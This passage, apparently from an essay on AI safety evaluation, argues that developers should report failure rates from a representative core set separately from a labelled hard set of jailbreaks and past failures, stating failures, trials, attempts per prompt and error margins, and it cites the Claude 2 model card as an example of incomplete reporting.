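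The hard set contains jailbreaks, past failures and the items that best separate current models, and the developer should label it that way. The developer also runs it on a deliberately unsafe model, so that readers can judge how strongly a pass indicates safety. The developer leaves results from the hard set out of the estimated failure rate unless it knows how common each kind of item is in real use.

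For both parts, the developer publishes the rules for choosing items, the models used to choose them, and the weights, which it can do without revealing the prompts. Each result should include the number of failures and trials, the number of attempts per prompt, and a margin of error or, if there were no failures, an upper limit on the failure rate. These details are often missing. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported that 4 of 328 prompts had produced a harmful response. Anthropic had sampled five responses per prompt but didn't report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful, so readers can't calculate the failure rate per response.

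The developer reports the two scores separately instead of averaging them, so a company with ordinary customers could choose model A and one that expects determined attackers could choose model B. For harms too rare to appear in the core, the developer would give an upper limit instead of a rate, along with the evidence from the hard set.

The core costs more to run than a short ranking test because measuring a failure rate near one in 1,000 takes thousands of items, and most of the responses will show no failure. Developers also have to keep part of the core private so that nobody trains a model on it. But once models pass every item in the hard set, developers can replace that set and still compare failure rates on the core over time.
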